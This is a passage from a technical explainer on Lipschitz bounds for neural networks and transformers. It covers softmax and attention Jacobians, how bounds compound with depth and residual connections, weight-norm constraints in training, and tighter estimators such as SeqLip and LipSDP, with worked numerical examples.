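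This lower bound grows with n at the same rate as the upper bound, but it doesn't contain the factor ‖A‖R². Another arrangement shows that this factor can matter too. One token lies at zero, and the others are split between two opposite points at distance R, as in the example with 0, t and −t. If A is a multiple of the identity matrix and ‖A‖R² is 100, the constant is at least about 100. For 196 tokens, the best upper bound from the three limits is about 1,500, so the worst case lies between about 100 and 1,500.

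The gap nearly closes when n is close to e^(2γR²). The lone token then receives about half of the other tokens' attention weight, so moving it changes both the average and the attention weights. For this case, Castin and colleagues prove that when R is large, there is a lower bound of about (γR²/2)√n, which contains both factors.

Arrangements in which the constant grows with R² are rare. Castin and colleagues multiply all tokens by the same growing factor, which keeps their directions and relative lengths fixed. For almost every starting arrangement, each token's attention weight eventually concentrates on a single token, the weights stop responding to small movements, and the local constant settles at no more than ‖W‖√n. The exceptions are ties, where a token gives its highest score to several tokens at once, as the zero token does in the earlier example. But at any finite size, the local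 constant is also large for inputs close enough to a tie, so a bound for the whole region must allow for them.

### The softmax Jacobian

The arrangements differ mainly in how strongly the attention weights respond to changes in the scores. The softmax Jacobian describes this response. For attention weights p₁, …, pₙ, its diagonal entries are pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and its off-diagonal entries are −pᵢpⱼ.

Three cases show how its spectral norm behaves:

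- If one token has all the weight, the norm is zero. Small changes in the scores don't dislodge it.
- If all n weights are equal, the norm is 1/n.
- If two tokens share the weight equally, the norm is 1/2. A small change in either score shifts weight directly from one to the other.

The spectral norm of the matrix is at most 1/2. The absolute values in row i add up to 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which reaches its maximum of 1/2 when pᵢ = 1/2. The matrix is symmetric, so its columns have the same sums, and the spectral norm of a matrix cannot exceed the larger of its maximum absolute row sum and maximum absolute column sum.

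Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, extended this argument to every ℓp norm and showed that no smaller constant works. In the maximum norm, softmax reaches 1/2 when one token has exactly half the weight. In the Euclidean norm with more than two tokens, it only approaches 1/2, because reaching it would require two tokens to hold all the weight, and softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero. With ten scores, two equal to 0 and eight equal to −20, Nair measured a ratio of 0.49999995.

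Many earlier papers used 1 as softmax's Lipschitz constant instead of 1/2. Nair lists nine of them, as well as one that claimed 1/4. Using 1 keeps a bound valid but doubles any part of it that passes through softmax, while using 1/4 can make a certified radius up to twice as large as the proof allows.

The limit of 1/2 applies only to the step from scores to weights, not to attention as a whole. The scores are products of tokens, and the weights multiply tokens again. In the example with 0, t and −t, the softmax Jacobian at the zero token has norm 1/3 for every t, while the derivative of the output grows with t². Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, also traces the difficulty of bounding attention to the scores. When each entry of each token can vary within its own interval, finding the worst-case output of a single attention head is NP-hard even for two tokens,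 so no efficient general method is known or expected. With the query fixed, the problem can be solved efficiently.

### A local bound that uses the attention weights

The theorems of Castin and colleagues use only the weight norms, R and n, so they give the same result whether attention is concentrated or spread out. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, proved a bound on the Jacobian at one input X that includes the attention weights:

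‖J(X)‖ ≤ ‖W‖ ( ‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ · maxᵢ ‖M(pᵢ)‖ ).

P is the n by n matrix of attention weights, and its norm ‖P‖ accounts for the change in the values. This norm is 1 when all weights are equal or when each token attends only to itself. It reaches √n when all tokens attend only to the same token.

The remaining product accounts for the change in the weights. The factor of 2 is there because the proof assigns the same limit to queries and keys. X is the matrix whose rows are the tokens, and ‖X‖ is its spectral norm, which is squared because the tokens enter both the scores and the average. M(pᵢ) is the softmax Jacobian for token i. The bound uses the largest Jacobian norm among the n tokens, so one token that splits its attention between two others can raise the bound for the whole layer.

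In the example with tokens 0, 10 and −10, ‖X‖² is 200 and ‖P‖ is about 1.1. The zero token weights all three tokens equally, which gives a softmax norm of 1/3, while each of the others attends almost entirely to itself. The bound is therefore 1.1 + 2 × 200 × 1/3, or about 134, while the actual Jacobian norm is 67. The bound is twice as large because it includes a key effect as large as the query effect, but changing the keys has no effect on the zero token's scores, which are always zero. Castin and colleagues' theorem gives about 625, but that figure covers any three tokens within a radius of 10.

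Yudin and colleagues also derived a quick estimate of the softmax norm that is never below the true value: p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights. For weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it gives the exact value, 0.28, while the row-sum argument gives 0.42. On attention weights from a large vision transformer, the estimate was on average 3.5% too high, compared with 85% for the row sums.

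How the local bound compares with the √n bound depends on the attention weights. For 196 tokens with ‖W‖ = 1 and ‖A‖R² = 100:

| Attention weights | Largest possible value of the local bound |
|---|---|
| Each token puts all its weight on one token | 14 |
| All weights equal | 201 |
| At least one token splits its weight equally between two others | about 19,600 |

The last figure is four times the 4,900 from Castin and colleagues' theorem. Yudin and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can grow in proportion to n rather than √n, but report that it is tighter in practice on vision transformers. An older bound, from a training method called Specformer, contains a factor of n(n + 1), which alone is 38,612 for 196 tokens. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) compares all three bounds and notes that none of them gives a finite constant for unbounded inputs.

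Separating the bound into factors also loses some information. If all tokens are identical and have length R, the averages do not depend on the attention weights, and the Jacobian norm is ‖W‖. The local bound is still ‖W‖(1 + 2‖A‖R²), or 201 in this setting, because ‖X‖² takes its largest possible value, nR². The softmax Jacobian cancels anything the tokens have in common, and the product of factors does not account for this.

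A certificate has to use the largest value of this bound over a ball, and the attention weights can change within that ball. When the movable token in the example is at 0.5, the derivative is 0.75, but a ball of radius 0.5 around that point includes zero, where the derivative is 67.

### Causal masking

Language models that generate text use causal masking, which lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Castin and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for this case, with n + 1 in place of 4n + 1:

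L ≤ √3 · ‖W‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(n + 1) + n).

For 196 tokens with ‖W‖ = 1 and ‖A‖R² = 1, the masked bound is 34 and the unmasked bound is 54. The proof for unmasked attention also holds with n + 1, so this difference does not show that masking makes attention more stable. The length-independent bound is the same with and without a mask.

Masking doesn't remove the worst case either. If the lone token comes first, every later token can still attend to it. The early tokens in the crowd give it at least as much weight as before, because they attend to fewer tokens in total.

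Masking does change the effect of a token's position, because changing token j can affect only outputs j to n. A change to the first token can therefore alter all n outputs, but a change to the last token can alter only the last output. That output changes by at most ‖W‖(1 + 2‖A‖R²) times the size of the change to the token, regardless of the text's length.

### Several attention heads

Transformers run several attention heads in parallel, each with its own A and W, and combine their results with an output matrix. Each head uses its own block of columns in this matrix, so the layer's output is a sum with one term per head. Kim and colleagues bound the layer's Lipschitz constant by multiplying each head's Lipschitz bound by the spectral norm of its block and adding the products.

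If each of 12 heads has a bound of 54 and the blocks have norm 1, the total bound is about 650. This assumes that a single input change is the worst case for all 12 heads and that it moves their outputs in the same direction.

Another method, which can give a tighter bound, treats the heads' outputs as one long vector. Yudin and colleagues show that the Jacobian norm of this vector is at most the square root of the sum of the heads' squared norms, which is about 190 here. Multiplying this value by the spectral norm of the whole output matrix gives a bound for the layer. If the matrix's norm is 1, the bound is less than a third of the sum. If all 12 blocks are identical, the matrix's norm is √12 and the two methods agree. The sum can also be smaller, for instance when the most sensitive heads have the smallest blocks, so both bounds are worth calculating.

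Neither method accounts for how the heads' weights interact. Two heads could respond to the same input change in opposite ways and cancel out, but both methods use only the size of each response. Castin and colleagues leave a finer bound for multi-head attention to future work.

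## How do depth and weight norms set the bound for a whole network?

Multiplying the Lipschitz bounds of successive layers gives a bound for the whole network, called the product bound. It grows exponentially with depth unless almost every layer has a bound close to 1. Residual connections, which most deep networks contain, make it grow faster. Designers can slow the growth by giving the residual blocks less weight and limiting the weight norms during training. A transformer trained with both measures matched the accuracy of an ordinary one only when its bound rose to 10²⁶⁴.

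### Two rules for combining layers

Suppose a layer f has a Lipschitz constant of 3 and the next layer, g, has a constant of 2. Two inputs that start a distance of 1 apart are at most 3 apart after f and at most 6 apart after g. In sequence, therefore, constants multiply:

Lip(g ∘ f) ≤ Lip(g) · Lip(f),

where Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant of f and g ∘ f means applying f first and then g.

If f and g instead receive the same input and the network adds their outputs, the constants add:

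Lip(f + g) ≤ Lip(f) + Lip(g).

This is because the change in the sum is the sum of the two changes, which cannot be longer than their lengths put together.

Both rules can be exact. Applying 3x and then 2x gives 6x, and adding them gives 5x. But adding 3x and −2x gives x, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1, while the addition rule still gives a bound of 5 because it uses the size of each layer's response and ignores its direction.

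The multiplication rule requires both constants to use the same norm for the vector that passes between the layers. Converting a Euclidean constant into one for the maximum norm can increase it by a factor of √d, which is 27.7 for a vector with 768 entries.

Some networks concatenate the outputs of parallel branches instead of adding them. If the branches have Lipschitz bounds of 3 and 2, the Euclidean bound for the combined output is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6. The same rule applies to the heads of an attention layer.

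These rules are enough to bound any network without loops. *Parseval Networks* (2017) applies them node by node, starting at the input, which covers both plain chains and networks whose layers sum several inputs. The result is the same as multiplying the constants along every path from input to output and adding up the products.

### How depth compounds small factors

Szegedy and colleagues were early to analyse a deep network in this way. Their bounds for AlexNet's eight weight layers multiply to about 790,000, which is an average factor of only 5.5 per layer. Modern networks are much deeper, so even smaller factors produce large bounds:

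| Bound for each layer | 12 layers | 48 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 3.1 | 97 |
| 1.5 | 130 | 2.8 × 10⁸ |
| 2 | 4,096 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |

A 48-layer chain has a bound of at most 10 only if the geometric mean of its layer bounds is at most 1.049. Because the layer bounds multiply, a small excess in each layer can push the network's bound far above 10.

Because the layers' norms multiply, a small reduction in each one greatly lowers the bound of a deep network. Cutting every norm by 10% divides the bound of a 48-layer chain by about 157. But the margins may shrink just as fast, and then the certified radius doesn't improve.

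### Residual connections

A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so the layer computes x + f(x). The path that skips the block has a constant of 1, and the addition rule gives

Lip(x + f(x)) ≤ 1 + Lip(f),

as *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* derives from a general theorem for networks with branches.

If a network has 24 residual layers and each layer's block has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the bound is 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. A signal can either pass through or skip each block, so there are 2²⁴ paths through the network, and each path contributes 1 to the bound. If every block is the identity, each layer doubles its input, and the network's Lipschitz constant equals the bound.

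Residual connections also make smaller weights less effective at lowering the bound. A layer with a constant of 0.5 halves the product in a plain chain, but a residual block with the same constant multiplies it by 1.5. Since 1 + Lip(f) is never below 1, no residual layer can offset the growth from earlier layers under this rule.

### A worked example with convolution and attention

Consider an invented image classifier with three parts:

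- a convolutional stem, which turns the image into tokens, with a constant of 2
- twelve transformer blocks, each containing an attention sublayer with a constant of 5 and a dense sublayer with a constant of 4
- an output layer with a constant of 2

The figures for the sublayers include any normalisation inside them. Without residual connections, each block has a bound of 5 × 4 = 20, and the whole network has a bound of 2 × 20¹² × 2, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶.

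Transformers put a residual connection around each sublayer. The block's bound is then (1 + 5) × (1 + 4) = 30, and the network's bound is

2 × 30¹² × 2 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁸.

At a margin of 2, this bound certifies a radius of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁹. Almost all of the bound comes from raising a moderate factor to the twelfth power. The stem and output layer contribute only a factor of 4, so computing their norms more precisely would hardly help.

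A constant of 5 is also low for attention. For 196 tokens at a realistic score size, the best bound from the previous section was about 1,500 for a single head. Replacing 5 with 1,500 would raise the network's bound to about 10⁴⁷.

### Giving the residual blocks less weight

The example has 24 residual connections, two in each block. Suppose each one computes a weighted average instead of a sum:

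(23/24)x + (1/24)f(x).

The attention sublayer now has a bound of 23/24 + 5/24 = 1.167, and the dense sublayer has a bound of 23/24 + 4/24 = 1.125. Their product gives a bound of 1.3125 per block. The factor for all twelve blocks falls from about 5 × 10¹⁷ to about 26, and the bound for the whole network falls to about 105. A margin of 2 then certifies a radius of 0.0135, roughly a tenth of the standard 36/255.

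With N residual connections and a constant of c for every block, this weighting gives a bound of

(1 + (c − 1)/N)^N,

which never exceeds e^(c−1), however large N is. For c = 5 the limit is about 55. When c is 1, the bound is exactly 1 at every depth. Adding layers therefore no longer causes unlimited growth, but the bound still rises steeply with c. If the attention constant is 1,500, the twelve blocks still contribute a factor of about 10²².

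Applying the weighted average to a trained network would change its predictions, so the network has to learn its weights with the average already in place. After 24 such layers, the path that skips every block carries only 36% of the original input, and each block adds only a small correction.

Training can also undo the benefit of the weighting. If the last matrix in a block grows by a factor of 23, the layer computes (23/24)(x + f(x)), which is an ordinary residual layer scaled down slightly. The weighting lowers the bound only while the blocks' own Lipschitz constants stay small.

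Large, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm*, used this weighting to keep a learning rate tuned on a small network suitable for wider and deeper ones. Their method gives every part of the network a sensitivity, which limits how much that part magnifies an input change. Sensitivities multiply for parts in sequence and add for parts in parallel. A residual network built from blocks of sensitivity 1 then also has sensitivity 1, whatever its depth. Their depth theorem bounds the network's second derivatives, which measure how quickly its slopes change, and these bounds don't depend on depth either.

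The guarantee holds only if each weight matrix stays within a norm limit. Large and colleagues chose starting weights that met this limit but did not enforce it during training, so the depth-independent bound is not guaranteed to hold for their trained networks.

Another way to stop residual layers from magnifying changes is to choose blocks that pull inputs together. For f(x) = −x/2, the addition rule gives a bound of 1.5, but x + f(x) is x/2, which has a Lipschitz constant of only 0.5. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* uses this kind of cancellation. Its attention and dense blocks take small gradient descent steps on a function, which limits the Lipschitz constant of the whole layer without relying on the sum 1 + Lip(f).

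### Limiting weight norms during training

Ordinary training tends to raise the product bound. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) tracked the product of a network's spectral norms during training and found that it kept growing after the gap between test error and training error had levelled off. However, the product divided by the margin fell. Part of the growth therefore came with larger margins, which offset its effect on the certified radius.

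Szegedy and colleagues had suggested penalising each layer's bound during training. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) enforced limits on the weight matrices after every training step. They also found that the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, affects how low the bound can be at a given accuracy.

They compared AdamW, a standard optimiser that adjusts the step for each weight separately, with Muon, which gives every matrix update a fixed spectral norm. The difference matters for weight decay, the common practice of shrinking all weights slightly at each step. Suppose an update has a spectral norm of at most η, the learning rate, and weight decay removes a fraction λη of the matrix. The norm can then grow only until the two effects balance:

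‖W‖(1 − λη) + η = ‖W‖, which gives ‖W‖ = 1/λ.

With λ = 0.1, the norm cannot exceed 10. AdamW roughly limits the size of each entry in the update, which is a much weaker restriction. If all entries of a 256 by 256 update equal η, its spectral norm is 256η, so the limit from weight decay is 256 times higher.

Newhouse and colleagues tested seven ways to restrict the weights. Three of them gave the best combination of accuracy and bound:

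- **Spectral normalisation** rescales the whole matrix so that its largest singular value meets the target.
- **Spectral hard capping** lowers only the singular values above the target.
- **Spectral soft capping** approximates this with two simple polynomials, x − αx³ followed by x + αx³. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 2 becomes 1.37, while one of 0.5 becomes 0.499.

For small dense networks trained with Muon on CIFAR-10, only these three methods had a lower Lipschitz bound than plain weight decay and came within one percentage point of its accuracy. The others came within four points. Thinking Machines' later *Modular Manifolds* proposes a version of Muon that keeps weight matrices on the Stiefel manifold, where all singular values equal 1.

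Networks with similar accuracy can have very different bounds. Two of the CIFAR-10 networks had three layers and reached about the same accuracy, but the one trained with Muon and soft capping had a bound of 15.2, while the one trained with AdamW and weight decay had a bound of 7,618.8, about 500 times higher.

These figures use the root-mean-square (RMS) norm, which is the Euclidean norm divided by the square root of the number of entries. The networks have 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, so the equivalent Euclidean bounds are 0.87 and 435. With the bound of 0.87, a margin of about 0.17 is enough to certify the standard radius, although the equivalent RMS figure of 15.2 would look too high for a useful certificate.

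Newhouse and colleagues then attacked both networks on 2,000 test images. As the permitted Euclidean change grew, the network with the lower bound lost accuracy and confidence more gradually, and the attack needed larger changes to fool it. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't certify robustness. The two networks also differed in their optimiser, learning rate and weight constraint, so the lower bound alone may not explain the improvement.

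### Bounding a transformer from its weight norms

Transformers need an extra step because the constant of an attention layer depends on the size of its inputs. Newhouse and colleagues removed layer normalisation, which would otherwise limit that size, to avoid its own very large constant. Their algorithm therefore tracks two quantities through the network, with α equal to 1 divided by the number of residual connections:

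1. **Activation size.** Activations are the vectors that pass between layers. The initial token vectors have an RMS norm of at most 1. At each residual connection, the new limit is (1 − α) times the old limit plus α times the largest possible output of the block.
2. **Lipschitz bound.** If the network up to this point has a bound of L and the next block has a bound of B, the new bound is (1 − α)L + αLB. For attention, B depends on the activation limit from the first step.

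The algorithm measures the whole set of tokens by the largest RMS norm of any token, which removes the factor of √n from the attention bound. If moving one token by 1 moves all n outputs by 1, the largest change is still 1. The improvement comes partly from how the norm measures change, because converting to the Euclidean norm over all tokens can bring √n back.

Attention also needs different scaling. Transformers normally divide each score by √d, which suits queries and keys that point in random directions. But if a query and key each have an RMS norm of 1 and point the same way, their dot product is d, and the score is still √d after the division. Dividing by d instead keeps the score between −1 and 1 for any query and key with an RMS norm of 1.

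With this scaling, Newhouse and colleagues prove that the change in the attention output is at most

max(1, v · max(q, k)) · (Δq + Δk + Δv),

where q, k and v are the largest RMS norms of the queries, keys and values, and Δq, Δk and Δv are the largest changes in them. If q, k and v are all at most 1, the first factor is 1. The queries, keys and values all come from the same tokens, so a change to a token can count three times. Multiplying the attention output by 1/3 compensates for this and gives the layer a constant of 1 when all its weight norms are also 1.

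For the dense sublayers, they divide GELU by 1.1289, its steepest slope, which gives it a Lipschitz constant of 1. The sublayer's bound should then be the product of its two weight norms, but their published formula divides that product by 1.1289 again. The second division is correct for the size of the activations but makes the Lipschitz bound slightly too low. For a network with twelve dense sublayers, the bound is too low by at most a factor of about 4.3, and by less than 10% when the weight norms are close to 1.

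### Accuracy under an enforced bound

The method worked well on a small scale. A transformer with 2 million parameters, trained to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works, reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline. But the baseline was a larger model trained with AdamW, possibly without careful tuning, so the comparison does not show that a low bound improves accuracy. The constrained model also needed each residual layer to have half the learning rate of the next, and Newhouse and colleagues could not explain why.

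They then trained models with 145 million parameters on internet text. The baseline came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model of this size to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible. The baseline's architecture has no finite bound under their method. The constrained models had 24 residual connections with the 23/24 and 1/24 weighting.

| Weight constraint | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy | Largest activation entry |
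|---|---|---|---|
| None (speedrun baseline) | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Norm 1, spectral normalisation | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Norm 8, hard cap | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% | 71 |
| Norm 8, soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Norm 8, spectral normalisation | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% | 103 |
| Norm 16, spectral normalisation | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

The model with a bound of 10 was much worse at predicting text than the baseline. Its loss was 5.05, equivalent to choosing among about 156 equally likely tokens, compared with 27 for the baseline. Matching the baseline required a norm limit of 16 and training on 2.8 billion tokens instead of 0.7 billion.

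Even a bound of 10 guarantees little when an attacker can replace whole words. The token vectors have an RMS norm of at most 1, so replacing one can move it by up to 2, and the bound then allows the output scores to move by up to 20. But this model's scores have an RMS norm of only about 8, so no two outputs can differ by much more than 16 anyway. The bound is more informative for small changes to the token vectors.

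A rough calculation shows how weight norms of 16 produce such a large bound. With an activation limit of 1, the first attention layer has a constant of 16⁴, or 65,536, which the weighting of 1/24 reduces to a contribution of about 2,700. Each block also raises the activation limit about 47-fold. Since the attention constant grows with the square of this limit, it rises about 2,200-fold from one block to the next. Over twelve blocks, the bound reaches about 10²⁷⁵, with an exponent close to the published one.

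Most of that comes from allowing the activations to grow. If they stayed at an RMS norm of 1, the same weights would give a bound of about 10⁵⁴, not counting the Lipschitz constant of whatever layer kept them there. The calculation allows activations of about 10²⁰ by the last block, but the largest entry that Newhouse and colleagues observed in a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160. They take the small activations as a sign that their bounds may be loose. However, the batch was ordinary text, and other inputs could produce larger activations.

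Even where the bound was useless for certification, the weight limits let the models train stably without layer normalisation, whereas the same architecture diverged without the limits. Newhouse and colleagues also retrained *LipsFormer*, an earlier transformer with weighted residual connections, on the same text. It reached 30.1% accuracy, lower than their own models with bounds of 10¹⁰⁵ and 10¹¹⁰. LipsFormer's bound was 10¹³⁰, but it comes from a different theorem and norm, so only the accuracies are directly comparable.

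Newhouse's earlier master's thesis, *Duality, Weight Decay, and Metrized Deep Learning* (2025), reported the same accuracies with bounds of 4 for the Shakespeare model and 600 and 10²⁷⁴ for the larger ones. The paper lowered these bounds to 2, 10 and 10²⁶⁴, and its accompanying data page gives the same figures. Lowering the bound from 600 to 10 brings the least accurate model into a useful range, but lowering it from 10²⁷⁴ to 10²⁶⁴ makes no practical difference for the model that matches the baseline.

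## Can the bound be computed more tightly?

The bound can be tightened for dense and convolutional networks. The product bound uses only the norm of each layer and does not account for how neighbouring layers interact. Methods that account for some of this interaction have lowered the bound by factors of 1.5 to 34 in published comparisons. Computing the exact constant is intractable in general, and most of the tighter methods do not apply to attention.

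### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) proved that computing the exact Euclidean constant is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Researchers therefore do not expect an efficient method that computes it for every network.

The difficulty comes from the number of possible Jacobians. A ReLU neuron is on (slope 1) when its input is positive and off (slope 0) when its input is negative. With one hidden layer, the Jacobian is W₁DW₀, where W₀ and W₁ are the weight matrices and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. A layer of n neurons therefore has up to 2ⁿ possible Jacobians, about a million for 20 neurons and about 10³⁰ for 100.

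The proof uses a network whose output is the sum of its hidden neurons. Its Jacobian is the sum of the weight vectors of the neurons that are on. If every combination of on and off neurons can occur, the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest sum of any subset of these vectors. Finding that subset is equivalent to maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube, a problem already known to be NP-hard.

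This result concerns the worst case, so it leaves room for good upper bounds and for exact answers on small networks. Two tiny networks with a single input help to compare the methods:

- ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1), which falls from 0 to −1 as x rises from −1 to 0 and is flat elsewhere
- ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x.

Both have a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a product bound of √2 × √2 = 2.

### SeqLip

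Scaman and Virmaux also proposed a tighter bound called SeqLip. The product bound is exact only if the direction that one layer stretches most can pass through the activation function and arrive in the direction that the next layer stretches most. SeqLip calculates how well each pair of neighbouring layers can line up:

1. Write each weight matrix as a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, using the singular value decomposition.
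2. Split the stretch of each inner matrix into two equal factors by taking square roots of the singular values. Assign one factor to the activation layer before the matrix and one to the activation layer after it. The first and last matrices have only one neighbouring activation layer, which receives the whole stretch.
3. For each activation layer, find the slopes between 0 and 1 that maximise the norm of the piece around it.
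4. Multiply the maxima.

A ten-layer network with 20 neurons per hidden layer has nine activation layers and 2¹⁸⁰ possible patterns of on and off neurons. SeqLip searches each activation layer separately, so each search covers only about a million patterns.

For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1), the Jacobian is s₁ − s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the slopes of the two neurons. Its largest absolute value is 1, so SeqLip is exact. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the Jacobian is s₁ + s₂. SeqLip gives a bound of 2 because it allows both neurons to be on at once, even though no input turns both on.

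Trying every pattern takes too long above about 20 neurons per layer, so Scaman and Virmaux use gradient ascent, which may stop before it reaches the maximum. For their convolutional networks, they also keep only the 200 largest singular values of each layer, which can only lower the result. The SeqLip values for large networks are therefore estimates, not proven bounds. Where they could compare gradient ascent with the exact maximum, the error was at most 1%.

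The gap that remains after SeqLip can be large. For a ten-layer network with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer, SeqLip reduced the product bound from 19,248 to 2,463, but a fine grid search over the inputs found a largest slope of only 17.1. For AlexNet, SeqLip reduced the product bound from 36.2 million to 5.45 million. The 36.2 million is higher than the 790,000 from Szegedy and colleagues' figures because the two groups used different weights.

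### LipSDP

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, which analyzes all layers at once. It replaces each activation function with a condition the function always satisfies, then proves a bound for every network whose activation functions satisfy these conditions.

The condition, called slope restriction, requires the line between any two points on the activation function's graph to have a slope between two limits, which are 0 and 1 for ReLU and tanh. If the input to a neuron with one of these activations changes by v, its output therefore changes by some p between 0 and v, so p(v − p) is never negative.

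Take a network with one hidden layer and let its input change by x. The inputs of the hidden neurons change by v = W₀x, their outputs change by p, and the network's output changes by W₁p. LipSDP gives each neuron a non-negative multiplier tᵢ and finds the smallest ρ for which

‖W₁p‖² + 2 Σᵢ tᵢpᵢ(vᵢ − pᵢ) ≤ ρ‖x‖²

holds for every x and every p. In the real network the sum is never negative, so ‖W₁p‖² is at most ρ‖x‖², and √ρ is a Lipschitz bound.

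Nobody has to check every x and p separately. Because all terms are quadratic, the inequality holds everywhere exactly when the matrix

```
[ −ρI      W₀ᵀT          ]
[ TW₀      −2T + W₁ᵀW₁   ]
```

has no positive eigenvalue. Here T is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers. The matrix depends linearly on ρ and T, which makes this a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation problem whose global minimum standard software can find.

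For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1), multipliers of 1 turn the left side of the inequality into x² − (x − p₁ − p₂)², which never exceeds x², so the bound is 1, the exact Lipschitz constant. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), LipSDP still gives 2 because its conditions also allow both neurons to be active at the same time.

Computation time rises quickly with the number of neurons. LipSDP-Neuron, the variant with one multiplier per neuron, took 5.2 seconds for a hidden layer of 500 neurons and 735 seconds for one of 3,000. LipSDP-Layer, which uses one multiplier per layer, was about a third faster on the larger network but gives looser bounds. For networks with many layers, Fazlyab and colleagues split the network into pieces of five layers and multiplied the pieces' bounds. This method has the same weakness as the product bound wherever two pieces meet.

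The LipSDP paper reports bounds that nearly equal the true constant for classifiers of handwritten digits. However, it estimates the true constant from the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which it treats as a lower bound. For ReLU networks, this norm can exceed the true constant. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has a true constant of 1, but the norm and LipSDP's bound are both 2, so LipSDP would appear to be exact.

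### An error in the most precise variant

A third variant, LipSDP-Network, adds a multiplier for every pair of neurons. It assumes that slope restriction also applies to the difference between two neurons, so that p₁ − p₂ always lies between 0 and v₁ − v₂.

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) showed in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* that this is false. Suppose one ReLU neuron's input rises from −1.5 to 0 and another's rises from 0 to 1. The inputs change by 1.5 and 1, a difference of 0.5. The outputs change by 0 and 1, a difference of −1, which is outside the permitted range.

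The mistake can make the certificate worthless. In ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1), both neurons receive the same input change, so the false condition implies that their outputs also change equally. The network's output would then never change, so LipSDP-Network accepts any positive number as a bound, however small. Pauli and colleagues found the same failure in a network of two tanh neurons that approximates a cosine and has a true Lipschitz constant of about 1.

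The theorem holds if T is restricted to a diagonal matrix. LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer already use a diagonal T, so their bounds remain valid. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) states the corrected theorem. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) also uses a diagonal T and cites the counterexamples. But the survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* still takes its permitted multipliers from the original, incorrect lemma.

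### Splitting the problem by layer

The LipSDP matrix has a row of blocks for every layer, so it grows with depth. But most of its blocks are zero, because each layer interacts directly only with its neighbours. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) used this pattern in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* to replace the one large constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones.

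Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, build on ECLipsE, their method from 2024, which works through the network one layer at a time. It carries forward a matrix M that summarises the constraints from all earlier layers. For activation slopes between 0 and 1, M starts as the identity matrix, and layer i updates it to

Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ ΛᵢWᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹WᵢᵀΛᵢ.

Λᵢ is the diagonal matrix of that layer's multipliers, which the method must choose so that all eigenvalues of Mᵢ are positive. After the last hidden layer, the method finds the largest F for which M − FWᵀW has no negative eigenvalue, where W is the output layer's weight matrix. The Lipschitz bound is 1/√F.

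Each step involves only matrices the size of one or two layers, so the total computation grows in proportion to depth. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that memory use does not grow with depth. A variant called ECLipsE-Fast chooses the multipliers by a formula instead of solving a small semidefinite program, which saves time but loosens the bound.

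The 2025 version computes local bounds. In a small region around one network input, each neuron's input stays within a limited interval, which narrows the range of possible slopes. For example, a tanh neuron whose input stays between 1 and 2 has a slope between 0.07 and 0.42 instead of between 0 and 1. A narrower range of slopes in one layer also narrows the input intervals in the next. Xu and Sivaranjani report that their bounds approach the norm of the Jacobian as the region shrinks, and that their algorithms run several orders of magnitude faster than traditional semidefinite methods.

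They describe the computation required by the original LipSDP as exponential in depth. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) instead describes its running time as polynomial, which is consistent with a matrix whose size grows in proportion to depth. The paper still considers LipSDP and its faster descendants generally much less scalable than the product bound.

### Polynomial optimisation

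*Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, 2020) introduced LiPopt, a method for single-output networks that is designed mainly for the maximum norm. The rate at which the output changes in a given direction is a polynomial in the slopes of the network's neurons and the entries of the direction. The largest value of this polynomial, with each slope allowed to vary freely between 0 and 1, is a Lipschitz bound.

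For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1), the rate of change for increasing x is s₁ − s₂. To prove that it never exceeds 1, we can write

1 − (s₁ − s₂) = (1 − s₁) + s₂.

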